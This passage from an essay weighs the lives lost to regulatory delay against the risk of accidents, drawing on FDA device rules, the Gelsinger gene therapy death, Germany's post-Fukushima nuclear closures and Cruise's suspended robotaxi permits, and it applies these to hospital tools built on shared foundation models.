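Delaying a product does more harm the better the product is. If the hospital system in the earlier example saved 100 lives a month instead of ten, waiting six months would lose 600 lives to avoid losing an average of 100. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that patients who don't take their medicines account for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that trouble getting a prescription causes about 30% of the problem. He has a product to sell, but even if he overstates the deaths tenfold,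 an easy way to renew prescriptions would be worth a good deal of risk.

Rules can also make products worse. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a post on an economics blog, argues that device makers avoid the latest technology because it would make their product harder to compare with one already on sale. Large companies can tolerate this because they own many of the older products and already employ people who know how the FDA works. A start-up must pay for that knowledge before it has sold anything. The gains among small firms in Rogers' study, and Stern's finding that poorer firms rarely go first, are good evidence that approval costs protect incumbents.

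Estimates of the total loss are much less certain. In a brief on an earlier draft of his paper, Rogers suggested that the United States might forgo as much as $55 billion a year by keeping its current Class II devices in that class. This assumes that moving them to Class I would have the same effect as it did for the devices already moved. The Mercatus Center's *Maze of FDA Regulations Slows Medical Innovation to a Crawl* argues plausibly that some devices arrive too late and that entrepreneurs never attempt others, but gives no count of either.

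### How one failure can set back a field

Lives lost to delay can also be an argument for strict rules, because a disaster can delay a technology for longer than a regulator would. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, many investors left the field, and the agency approved no gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. His death doesn't explain the whole delay, because the science was also immature.

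After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed nuclear plants. Economists later estimated that air pollution from the fossil fuels burned in their place caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The hospital example leaves out deaths caused by this kind of reaction to an accident. If the defect killed 2,000 people and public anger then kept a repaired version out of hospitals for five years, another 600 people would die. Releasing the system immediately would then be 70 lives worse than waiting, instead of 40.

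One company's safety failure doesn't always hurt its competitors. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it said the company had withheld information, and General Motors abandoned the business a year later. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and expanded into new cities. It had its own cars, its own software and a published safety record, so regulators could judge it separately. Companies that build on a shared foundation model would find it harder to be judged separately. If 20 hospital tools use the same model and one of them kills a patient, the other 19 will need their own evidence that they are safe.
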